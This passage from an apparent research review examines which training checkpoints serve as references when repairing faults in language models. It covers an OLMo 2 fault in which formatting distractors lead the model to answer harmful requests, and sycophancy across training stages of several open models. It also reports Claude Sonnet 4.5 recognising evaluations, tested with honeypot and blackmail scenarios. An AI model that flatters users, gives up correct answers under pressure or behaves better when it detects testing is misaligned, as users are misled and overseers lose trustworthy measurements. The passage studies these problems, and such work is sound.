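| Measure | SFT | DPO | Removal, probing vector | Switching, probing vector | Switching, random |
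|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | about 0 | 7.63 | 2.86 (63%) | 1.66 (78%) | 4.96 (35%) |
| GSM8K | 53.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 (−2%) | 68.2 (23%) | 68.5 (21%) |
| XSTest | 14.4 | 6.8 | 9.2 (32%) | 11.2 (58%) | 10.8 (53%) |
| IFEval | 65.2 | 70.9 | 71.7 (−14%) | 73.7 (−49%) | 73.5 (−46%) |

High recovery is desirable only in the row for harmful answers. DPO raised the model's maths score on GSM8K by almost 19 points, so a recovery of 23% there means the repaired model lost nearly a quarter of that gain. DPO also halved the rate of needless refusals, and switching the labels undid more than half of that improvement. Both losses would improve a score that measured general closeness to the SFT checkpoint.

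This could change which repair looks best. Averaged over harmful answers, GSM8K and XSTest, recovery is 31% for removal by the probing vector and 36% for random switching. Random switching scores higher, even though it leaves 4.96% harmful answers instead of 2.86%, because it makes the model worse at mathematics and more likely to refuse. When IFEval is added to the average, removal scores higher, at 19% to 16%. The SFT checkpoint itself would score 100% on either average.

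The differences on XSTest are uncertain. The two models repaired with the probing vector have standard errors of 1.8 points after removal and 2.0 after switching. If the SFT and DPO checkpoints have errors of about 2.2 and 1.6 points, as sampling on the same number of questions would suggest, the 32% recovery after removal has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, and the 58% recovery after switching has one of about 32. So the rise in refusals after removal may be chance, and even the rise after switching is less than two standard errors from zero. The GSM8K figures are more certain. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 or 1.3 points and the gap between the checkpoints is wide, so the 23% recovery has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. On IFEval the gap is only 5.7 points and each score has a standard error of 1.8 or 1.9, so the recoveries are mostly noise.

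Targeted switching and its random control changed GSM8K and XSTest by nearly the same amounts, so the side effects seem to come from reversing labels at all, not from which labels were reversed. Random removal raised needless refusals to 8.8%, close to the 9.2% after targeted removal. With errors this large, a small extra harm from targeting refusal-related pairs could easily have gone unnoticed.

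The SFT checkpoint's low harm rate may partly reflect excessive caution, since the checkpoint also refuses 14.4% of the safe questions in XSTest. Sun, Conmy and Engels found a similar pattern in the next generation of the model in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, where safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B Instruct rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A checkpoint taken near the peak of caution sets a demanding standard for handling harmful requests, but is a poor reference for harmless ones.

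A better score would measure harm against the SFT checkpoint and DPO's improvements against the DPO checkpoint. By that score, removal by the probing vector eliminates 63% of the fault and keeps all of the gain in mathematics, while switching eliminates 78% of the fault and keeps 77% of the gain. Someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements, because comparing the checkpoints shows only that they differ.

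Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* takes roughly this approach in its follow-up experiments on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained on Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. DPO on this data improved general performance but made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire reports that changing the data or the training gave similar gains in performance over the SFT checkpoint without the loss of safety. The Allen Institute (Ai2) points out that this kind of tracing was possible because it publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers.

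### Changes that are not faults

DPO also changed how OLMo 2 writes. On 500 random user prompts, the DPO checkpoint used about 6.1 bold markers per answer, compared with about 1.1 for the SFT checkpoint. The DPO checkpoint's replies to short greetings such as "Hello" averaged about 34 tokens, up from 20. Xiao and Aranguri treat neither change as a safety problem, but both changes would add to any overall measure of distance from the SFT checkpoint.

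They found these changes with a method meant to catch faults nobody has thought to test for. They took random samples of user prompts and training pairs, computed the similarity between every behaviour-change vector and every datapoint vector, and used software to group prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group contained answers with bold headings, another contained wordy greetings, and others contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused but the DPO checkpoint answered. A person had to look through the groups to decide which mattered.

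The paper presents the formatting trigger as a discovery of this method. Goodfire is more cautious and does not claim that grouping alone would find the fault again, because the relevant groups mixed requests containing distractors with other kinds of harmful requests. The researchers had first noticed the fault through the unusual format of some prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Even in this favourable case, comparing the checkpoints produced a list of differences in which the fault did not clearly stand out.

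For some differences it isn't clear which checkpoint is at fault. In the Dolci data, Goodfire found a group of pairs about fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The preferred answers describe the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Goodfire calls the group very unwelcome, and it is hard to imagine that the developers wanted it. But such a story harms nobody, so DPO may equally have corrected a needless refusal. The recovery fraction would count a return to refusing as a successful repair.

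Another group concerned links, which the model gave in much greater numbers after DPO, particularly when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. Almost all of these links were made up. Goodfire's repairs only partly reversed the increase. The number of links before DPO might not be a good target, because the SFT checkpoint may give fewer links but with just as large a share of them made up, as in the earlier example of citations.

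### Was the SFT checkpoint clean?

Treating the SFT checkpoint's harm rate on the 120 test prompts as zero makes little difference to the two recovery fractions, which would rise by about one percentage point if the true rate were 0.1%. But even with a low rate on these prompts, the checkpoint could still have a latent flaw or show the same fault in other contexts.

The 150 prompts behind the probing vector cannot be used to answer the question, because Xiao and Aranguri kept only prompts on which the SFT checkpoint's answers showed no harm. It would be more useful to know how many of the original 8,000 prompts they excluded because the SFT checkpoint had already given harmful answers. Even for the prompts they kept, finding no harm in 100 answers in one condition is compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 3%.

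They also steered the SFT checkpoint by multiplying the probing vector by 2 and adding it to the activations at layer 20 while the model wrote its answers. On the 120 test prompts, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29%. Without the distractors, the same intervention had almost no effect. With the alternative vector, which used the DPO checkpoint's activations for the harmful answers, the rate rose to 19%.

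This is good evidence that the probing vector is connected with the fault and not just with harmful text in general. It also shows that the SFT checkpoint can produce these answers without further training, so the fault counts as latent in that checkpoint.

That standard is easy to meet, however. A model trained on a large part of the internet can write an insult, even if it normally refuses to. Xiao and Aranguri cite earlier work that traced refusal in language models to a single direction in their activations. Steering a model away from refusal may make it comply whether or not it has any particular weakness. Similarly, Kassem and colleagues could steer even a clean model into asserting the planted falsehood about baking.

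The difference between prompts with and without a distractor is more interesting, because the researchers added the same vector in both cases. The SFT checkpoint's refusals may already have been weaker when a formatting instruction was present, though not weak enough to fail in ordinary tests. DPO would then have made an existing weakness worse. But the vector comes from harmful answers that often followed the formatting instruction and refusals that mostly ignored it, so it may partly represent following that instruction, which would have little effect when the prompt contains no such instruction. In that case, the dependence on the trigger came from the DPO checkpoint's answers, through the vector.

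Steering also doesn't show how easily the fault would appear by itself. The steered SFT checkpoint gave harmful answers almost four times as often as the DPO checkpoint, so steering probably affected the model more strongly than DPO had. It would help to measure how far DPO moved the activations along this direction and test whether steering by that amount is enough to produce the fault. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how fragile the refusals are in general. A more direct test would be to train the SFT checkpoint further on harmless data and see whether the fault appears.

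There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that an SFT checkpoint can be entirely free of a fault that DPO brings out. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's follow-up, start from a known result about training that maximises a reward and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal outcome is

π*(y|q) ∝ π_ref(y|q) · exp( s(q, y) / β )

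Here π_ref is the probability of answer y to prompt q under the starting model, s is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and π* is the probability after training. Training multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero would stay at zero. If the SFT checkpoint gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples, training would have to multiply the odds by about 80 to reach 7.63%.

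Bhalla and colleagues add that if a behaviour is too rare at the SFT stage, preference training can hardly teach it without damaging the model's other abilities. In their experiments, they planted traits such as a habit of mentioning goblins. The model did not show some of these traits by default, so they had to add examples to the SFT data as well as the preference data.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. The formula rules out a perfectly clean reference but allows one that is clean for all practical purposes. Real training also changes weights that many prompts share, so training on one kind of request can affect answers to others in ways the formula does not describe. For OLMo 2, the argument suggests that sampling many more answers from the SFT checkpoint would be worthwhile, since rates of one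 in 10,000 and one in 100 are hard to tell apart with only 100 answers per prompt.

In OLMo 3, the fault was clearly already present in the earlier checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri applied their grouping method to the 7B version and found a group of harmful roleplay requests that the model seemed to comply with only after DPO. They then ran the group's prompts through both checkpoints 50 times each. The DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers in 70.0% of samples, and the SFT checkpoint already did so in 39.3%. The grouping method compares one answer from each checkpoint, so a prompt that the SFT checkpoint refused by chance could look like one it always refuses.

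DPO made this fault much worse, but the SFT checkpoint already gave harmful answers 39.3% of the time. Suppose a repair lowered the rate from 70.0% to 45%. With the SFT checkpoint as reference, the recovery fraction would be 25 / 30.7, or 0.81, although the repair would have removed only 36% of the harmful answers. A repair that left 39.3% of answers harmful would get a perfect score of 1, and one that removed the fault altogether would score 2.3.

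## Sycophancy in open models: which stage, if any, is free of it

The SFT checkpoint was a fairly good reference for the fault in OLMo 2 because ordinary tests found almost none of the fault in it. Finding a reference is harder for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Several groups have measured sycophancy at successive stages of the same open models and disagree about where it comes from, partly because the word covers at least three behaviours.

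A model can give up a correct answer when the user objects to it. It can agree with an opinion the user has stated, even on a question that may have no right answer. It can also flatter or validate users, for instance by comforting someone who has plainly treated a friend badly instead of telling them so. A checkpoint may show one of these behaviours and not the others, so it can be a good reference for one and a bad one for another.

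In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it (recounted in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). But in 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, tested OpenAI's base models with one of their tests, which asked about opinions on language-processing research, and found little or no sycophancy. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Outsiders can now test the intermediate training stages of open models, but not those of commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which reports of reduced sycophancy compare released versions.

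### The base model looks best on two tests and worst on a third

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on the released stages of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The Allen Institute made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, and SmolLM3 is from Hugging Face.

The answer-flip test uses 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. When a checkpoint answers one correctly, GPT-5.5 invents a wrong answer and a simulated user claims it is correct. The mildest challenge only states this claim, and the strongest adds a made-up citation. The score is the share of challenges after which a judge model marks the checkpoint's new answer as wrong. Half of the challenges appear in a fresh prompt, before the question, so the test partly measures deference to a user's claim, not only whether the checkpoint abandons an answer it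 has already given.

In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a two-option question. The score is the share of clear answers that match the user's view, and a model with no lean would score 50%. The social test uses requests for advice, statements with built-in assumptions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A judge marks whether each answer validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. The table averages four of these rates, and all figures are percentages.

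| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
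| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

In all three families, the base model scores lowest of these four stages on opinions and social sycophancy but highest on answer flips. Someone repairing Tülu 3 would choose the base model as a reference for the first two, but no earlier checkpoint is clearly better than the final model on answer flips.

SmolLM3 also has a published checkpoint from after mid-training. It changed its answer in only 24.5% of challenges, the lowest rate of any SmolLM3 stage, and SFT raised that to 53.4%. But the same mid-training checkpoint sided with the user on 96.1% of opinion questions, more than any other stage.

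Even the jump from 24.5% to 53.4% may not be entirely due to sycophancy. The rate rose from 8.2% to 37.0% on mathematics and from 69.6% to 86.0% on medical questions. The mid-training checkpoint writes out its reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues ran the later checkpoints with reasoning switched off. A model that works through a sum is more likely to detect an error in the user's figure, so SFT may have appeared to add sycophancy partly because the later checkpoint reasoned less.

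Ability also affects the comparison with base models. After SFT, OLMo 3's flip rate fell from 76.8% to 46.9% on mathematics but rose from 84.1% to 86.7% on medical questions. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 also flipped less on mathematics after SFT and considerably more on medical questions. The lower overall rate after SFT therefore comes from the mathematics questions, where a more capable model can check the user's claim.

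Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after the preference stage, and on average SFT checkpoints were about as sycophantic as final models. These ratios are less informative for the opinion test, where the neutral score is 50%. OLMo 3 was 21.6 points above neutral as a base model, 29.6 after SFT, 31.8 after DPO and 43.5 after RL. The SFT checkpoint therefore has 68% of the final model's lean when measured from neutral, compared with 85% when measured from zero. DPO still adds little, but RL adds more than SFT does.

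### Does DPO double sycophancy in OLMo 3?

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They find that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B rises from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO and is 33.0% after RL.

The test starts with a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. After the model answers correctly, the user objects with one of eleven messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." A program reads the letter of the new answer, and the score is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. The DPO checkpoint's score varied widely with the wording of the objection, from 0% for one message to 92.1% for another.

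Both groups tested the same Instruct checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, so a difference between model variants does not explain the results. Almost everything else differs:

| | Blank and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, answer flips | Yang and colleagues, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General knowledge, multiple choice | Mathematics and medicine, free answers | Politics, philosophy, language research |
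| Selection | 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly | Questions that the checkpoint itself answered correctly | All answers with a clear stance |
| What the user does | Objects without naming another answer | Insists on a particular wrong answer | States a view, then asks |
| Scoring | Program reads a letter | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Base | not tested | 78.4% | 71.6% |
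| SFT | 12.5% | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 63.8% | 81.8% |
| After RL | 33.0% | 67.9% | 93.5% |

The two sets of measurements do not conflict. Yang and colleagues' figures (8.0 points from SFT, 2.2 from DPO and 11.7 from RL) are for agreement with opinions, which Blank and colleagues did not test. The answer-flip test, where DPO added 3.3 points, is the closer comparison.

A further experiment by Blank and colleagues probably explains why even that increase is small. They tried six more messages in which the user names a specific wrong option, as in "No, the answer is B." The SFT checkpoint switched in 97.5% of these conversations, the DPO checkpoint in 96.7% and the final model in 94.5%. Because the SFT checkpoint already switches almost every time, DPO can hardly raise the rate. Every challenge in Yang and colleagues' test also supplies an alternative answer. Blank and colleagues say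 that the extra messages don't affect their findings, because they rely on how the models compare with each other and the ranking of models mostly stays the same. But the ranking of these three checkpoints does change, since the SFT checkpoint now has the highest rate.

One of the two papers concludes that preference training plays a secondary role, and the other that it can produce sycophancy. Each is right about what it measured. Both found that DPO reduced answer-flipping in Tülu 3, from 50.9% to 45.1% in one test and from 11.4% to 7.0% in the other. The same kind of training stage can raise sycophancy in one model and lower it in another, depending on its data.

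Comparing one checkpoint with the next also has limits. The 8.0 points that Yang and colleagues assign to SFT cover everything between the base model and the Instruct SFT checkpoint, including the SFT of the Think version. The 11.7 points from RL are harder to explain, because the institute released the prompts and rewards for that stage but not the answers the model wrote during training. This increase was also specific to opinions. RL raised the answer-flip score by 4.1 points and slightly lowered the social score.

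### When a base model scores low because it can't answer

Base models often repeat themselves or invent the user's next question instead of answering. A judge looking for emotional validation will find none in such text and will mark it as free of sycophancy.

To correct for this in the social test, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini pick out the answers that were fluent and addressed the user's situation. OLMo 3's base model gave such answers to 36% of the advice questions, 15% of the forum posts and 23% of the statements. For base models, the scores in the first table count only these answers. The next table shows the average of the same four rates with and without the filter.

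| Model | Base, all answers | Base, coherent answers only | SFT, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 36.9% | 52.9% | 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 (Llama 3.1 base) | 37.6% | 47.5% | 74.5% |
| SmolLM3 | 30.0% | 41.2% | 76.6% |

Counting only coherent answers narrows the gap between base and SFT by 10 to 16 points, but a large gap remains, so the rise at SFT is mostly real. The filter can change a single measure much more. On advice questions, OLMo 3's base model validated the user in 26.4% of all answers, not far above the 19.3% for human-written answers, but in 47.1% of coherent answers.

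This would change the score of a repair. Suppose a repair lowered the final model's validation rate on advice questions to 60%. With the unfiltered base model as reference, the recovery fraction is (88.7 − 60) / (88.7 − 26.4) = 0.46. With the filter, the recovery fraction for the same repair is (88.4 − 60) / (88.4 − 47.1) = 0.69.

Filtering leaves far fewer questions for the base model than for the other checkpoints, perhaps the ones that are easiest to answer in a sympathetic tone. A fairer comparison would score every checkpoint on only the questions that the base model answered coherently.

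Malformed answers can also produce extreme scores. In another part of the social test, models had to say in a fixed format whether the writer of a forum post was at fault, and people on the forum had judged that every one of these writers was. The SmolLM3 mid-training checkpoint never gave a readable verdict, and because unreadable answers counted as not sycophantic, it scored a perfect 0%. The SmolLM3 base model sided with the writer on 0.2% of posts and the OLMo 3 base model on 99.7%, because each gave almost the same verdict whatever the post contained.

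The prompt format may be a problem even when the answers are coherent. Base models have no chat format, so in the answer-flip test Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript that ended, after the user's objection, with the words "Revised Answer:". A model that continues text is likely to write a new answer after such a label. The later checkpoints' prompts had no similar label, which may help explain why the base models flipped so often. The opinion test has a similar weakness because the whole prompt is written in the first person by someone who has just described their views. A base model that picks the matching option might be predicting how that person would answer their own question.

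### A flip depends on how sure the model was

Two checkpoints can flip at different rates although the user's claim influences them equally, because one was surer of its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two effects in 13 checkpoints from five model lines, including OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each option directly from the model's output. For the model's own answer a and the suggested option x, they compute

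lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to x only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. In an invented example, a base model has a lead of 1, a later checkpoint has a lead of 3, and the user's claim pushes each by 2. Only the base model switches, even though the claim moved both by the same amount.

With this method, Yao and colleagues find that every base model defers to claims in the prompt. The base models rank sources in the same order as the models trained from them, with a professor's claim shifting the answer more than a claim from someone described as unreliable. Post-training changes the size of these effects and makes models more confident in their answers. A base model is therefore a poor reference for how a model without deference would behave. Removing all deference would not be a sensible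 target either, since a model ought to give some weight to what an expert says.

The pattern was different when users objected to a model's answer in conversation. If the user gave no reason or alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model, even when the two were equally confident. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones.

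These results suggest that a lower flip rate could be misleading, because training that makes a model more certain of everything would lower the rate but also make the model keep its wrong answers when corrected. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the final OLMo 3 model gave up correct answers in 67.9% of challenges and replaced wrong answers with the right one in 72.0%. It gave way nearly as often when the user was wrong as when the user was right, although the two figures come from different questions. A good repair would lower the first figure without lowering the second, and a recovery fraction based only on the first would not show whether the second had also fallen.

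### The same average on different questions

*Locating Sycophancy* finds that base models rarely give in and change their answers. But Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, find sycophancy in most of the base models they tested. They ran 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines, 504 of them from pretraining, on 240 short moral accounts. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.

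Their method fixes the assistant's first answer. The researchers write it themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Capitulation is the extra flipping that disagreement causes:

S = ½ Σ_r [ flip(r, opposing opinion) − flip(r, neutral remark) ]

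Here r is the answer written for the model, and flip is the probability that its second answer differs from r. The neutral remark matters because early checkpoints often change their answer for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B switched away from r 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Without the subtraction, that instability would have counted as sycophancy.

These choices may explain the conflict with Yao and colleagues. A base model may be less likely to keep an answer that somebody else wrote for it than one it generated itself, as in the other study. In the main measure here, the user also states the opposite view, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models' answers were steady when the user merely objected. The questions also differ, with moral judgements in one study and mostly factual questions in the other. No study has yet varied these factors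 one at a time on the same base models, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour base models have.

Huang and Cai also show that "base model" is too imprecise a description. In OLMo 3 7B, S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix, and it is 0.54 in the published base model. A checkpoint from just before mid-training would be a better reference on this measure, though probably a less capable model. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, S stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon, another open model, yielded to users from its earliest published checkpoint. The disagreement of 2022 and 2023 may likewise have arisen partly because the base models had different training data.

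Later training raised average sycophancy in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 0.11 between the base and the final model. Many base models are sycophantic on different questions from their final models, even though their averages are roughly the same.

To measure this, Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure moved each checkpoint on each of the 240 items, which they call its item map. They then tried to predict the final model's map from an earlier checkpoint. Some items are unstable even without pressure, so they first predicted as much as they could from the earlier checkpoint's answers under no pressure. Their score is the share of the remaining error that its item map removes:

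I = 1 − (error using unpressured answers and map) / (error using unpressured answers alone)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the map adds nothing. For six final models that share a base with others, each model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98 for the user's stated opinions. Models from the same base with different post-training scored at most 0.44, and the base models at most 0.15. Averaged over all the kinds of pressure tested, the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 0.53 and its DPO checkpoint 0.92. Base models were good predictors only for some RL-Zero versions, which skip SFT and DPO.

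Two models trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base differed greatly on the peanut story. After the user disagreed, the flip probability rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for Nous Research's Hermes 3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's Instruct model.

So matching the reference's average is weak evidence that a repair has worked. A repaired model could reach the SFT checkpoint's flip rate and still flip on questions where that checkpoint did not. Comparing the models question by question would reveal this, and the checkpoint just before the final stage is the most useful guide to which questions to test. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the fifth of items on which each model was most sensitive to pressure. The list from its own DPO checkpoint matched 90% of the final model's list, while the list from another model with the same base matched 50%. Because the DPO checkpoint is so similar to the final model,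 it is a poor stand-in for a model without the fault.

### Can anyone train a sibling without the sycophancy?

If a few preference pairs had taught OLMo 3 to abandon its answers, researchers could remove them and rerun DPO, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2. Blank and colleagues searched the DPO data and found no such pairs. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, and both answers comply in all of them. A judge model found slightly less agreement with the user in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, so on its face the data trains the model to correct users.

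Xiao and Aranguri's method of ranking pairs did not help either. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked of about 260,000 pairs left the sycophancy rate roughly unchanged. This replication took the activations for the DPO checkpoint's answers from that checkpoint itself, a version of the method that had worked less well for OLMo 2, so that choice might partly explain the failure. But in a simpler experiment, training on 75,000 pairs picked at random from one part of the data was enough to bring the rate to 31.1%, almost exactly that of the official DPO checkpoint. If any 75,000 of these pairs have this effect, removing a small selection of them cannot solve the problem.

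The signal seems to come from which models wrote the answers. For about half of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. On Blank and colleagues' test, the large model gives up correct answers 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. DPO trains on the contrast between the two models' answers, and this appears to pass on the large model's tendency to give up correct answers, even when the training answers are about unrelated subjects. The researchers trained 15 versions with different pairs of answer-writing models, and the logarithm of the ratio between each pair's rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

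Yang and colleagues, by contrast, trace the problem to the SFT data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates sycophantic from other answers, and measured how strongly the training examples activate it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but OLMo 3 saw 17 times as many SFT examples. These scores are weak evidence about DPO, which learns from the difference between two answers rather than their average score. The direction also probably doesn't represent only sycophancy, because the highest-scoring source for OLMo 3 consisted of mathematics problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cows.

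If the choice of answer writers causes the fault, a sibling run could use the same prompts with different writers. Several of Blank and colleagues' runs come close to this. All the runs below start from the SFT checkpoint and use the same prompt source.

| Preferred / rejected answers from | Flips after a bare objection | Flips when the user names a wrong answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
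| No DPO (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B (original) | 38.1% | 98.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / Qwen3 32B (reversed) | 0.6% | 81.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 98.1% | 56.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 11.9% | 96.8% | 57.6% |

Reversing the original pair almost removes the fault after a bare objection, but it damages the model. Part of the lost accuracy comes from long answers that were cut off before giving a letter. The run with OLMo 2 answers looks much more useful, with slightly less flipping than the SFT checkpoint and almost the same accuracy as the original run. But MMLU scores barely differ between the SFT checkpoint and the original DPO run, so they can't show whether the OLMo 2 run gained the chat quality and other benefits that DPO normally brings. Flipping may have stayed low with the two Qwen models of similar size simply because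 their answers differed too little to teach the model much.

If a repair of the original run lowered its flip rate to 20%, the recovery fraction would be 0.71 against the SFT checkpoint, 0.69 against the OLMo 2 sibling and 0.48 against the reversed one. The agreement between the first two is encouraging, because the SFT checkpoint has had no preference training and the OLMo 2 sibling has. None of the siblings is a useful reference for the other version of the fault, since they all still flip in more than 80% of cases when the user names a wrong answer.

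Tülu 3's official DPO checkpoint changes its answer after 7.0% of bare objections. Blank and colleagues reran the DPO stage on the same prompts with answers from the two Qwen models, and the rate rose to 27.0%, with MMLU accuracy one point higher. Anyone testing a repair on the rerun model could use the official checkpoint as the reference. Even this pair is not a clean counterfactual, because the two sets of training answers differ in many ways besides sycophancy.

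### A reference for each measure

For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the choice of reference might look like this:

| Behaviour | Most suitable reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer after a bare objection | SFT checkpoint, or a sibling with different answer writers | The SFT checkpoint still flips in 12.5% of cases |
| Giving up a correct answer when the user names another | None of the post-trained checkpoints | All flip in over 94% of cases on MMLU questions |
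| Siding with a stated opinion | DPO checkpoint, for the part that RL added | It already agrees 81.8% of the time, where 50% is neutral |
| Validating the user | Base model, coherent answers only | Few usable answers, and far more validation than in human ones |
| Accepting the premise of forum posts | DPO checkpoint | It still accepts the premise in 70.5% of answers |

In the last row, the earlier checkpoints are more sycophantic than the final model. On the forum posts, the base model accepted the writer's account in 89.8% of answers and the SFT checkpoint in 87.7%, compared with 74.3% for the final model and 64.6% for people. DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to question a user's story, but also more comforting. Where human answers exist, as in most of the social test, they are probably a better target than any checkpoint.

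The table would also look different for Tülu 3, whose final version flips after 5.3% of bare objections and whose SFT checkpoint flips after 11.4%. If a repair lowered the final version's rate to 3%, the recovery fraction against the SFT checkpoint would be (5.3 − 3) / (5.3 − 11.4) = −0.38. The fraction is negative despite the improvement because the SFT checkpoint flips more often than the final version did before the repair.

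## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: comparing versions of commercial models

Only a company's own staff can compare checkpoints from the middle of a commercial model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that its researchers compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model before release, as part of what they believe was the first audit of a frontier model's activations. Nobody had planted a flaw, and the researchers were not looking for a particular one. The comparison pointed to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, the tests make it look safer than it will be in use.

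### One autoencoder for two checkpoints

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and checked that it worked on others. The reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable, so the researchers could use one list of features for both models. The autoencoder might still lack a feature for a concept that only the final model had learned, and such a small gap would hardly change the average error.

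The researchers then ran both models on eight sets of prompts. Four place the model in a story where it could do something wrong, such as blackmail, financial crime or sabotaging research. One of these four contains "honeypots", invented scenarios in which a bad action would serve the AI's own interests. Two more ask for opinions and test for sycophancy. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions written by a language model, are mainly controls. For each set, the researchers averaged every feature's activation over all tokens and ranked the features by how much this average rose from the early checkpoint to the final model.

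Four features stood out on the tests of misbehaviour. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for any rank below tenth.

| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime | Chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | – |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | – |

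The honeypot column is the most informative because the researchers measured it on the prompts alone. For the other three tests, they included the models' answers, so a feature could have risen only because the final model wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

The feature labels may be misleading. The feature that rose most on the financial-crime test is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", an odd match for the subject. It may respond to role-play in general, which would fit with the features for fiction, but the label alone isn't enough to tell.

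Among the features that fell on the honeypots and similar tests, the most notable were one for harmful AI characters with a mystical tone and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these drops as a sign that the model really improved. On the opinion questions, the feature that fell most represents an AI reflecting on itself, so post-training may also have made the model less inclined to talk about itself.

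### What the control datasets rule out

Many features changed a lot on the random chat questions, but the changes were mostly related to format. Nine of the ten features that rose most respond to things like the colon after the user-turn label or the first word of the user's message. Post-training uses this format constantly, so an early checkpoint has been trained on it less. Any comparison of the two models on chat prompts will therefore show changes in formatting features, whatever else has changed.

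A control helps interpret the sycophancy results. Two of the ten features that rose most on those prompts also appear in the list for random chat questions. They respond to the start of a user's message and the colon after the user's label. A third responds to the marker before Claude's reply. Most of the other seven concern explanatory or encyclopaedic writing. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing with the user. A stricter control would use questions on the same subjects with the user's opinion removed, since a model that explains more everywhere would produce the same features.

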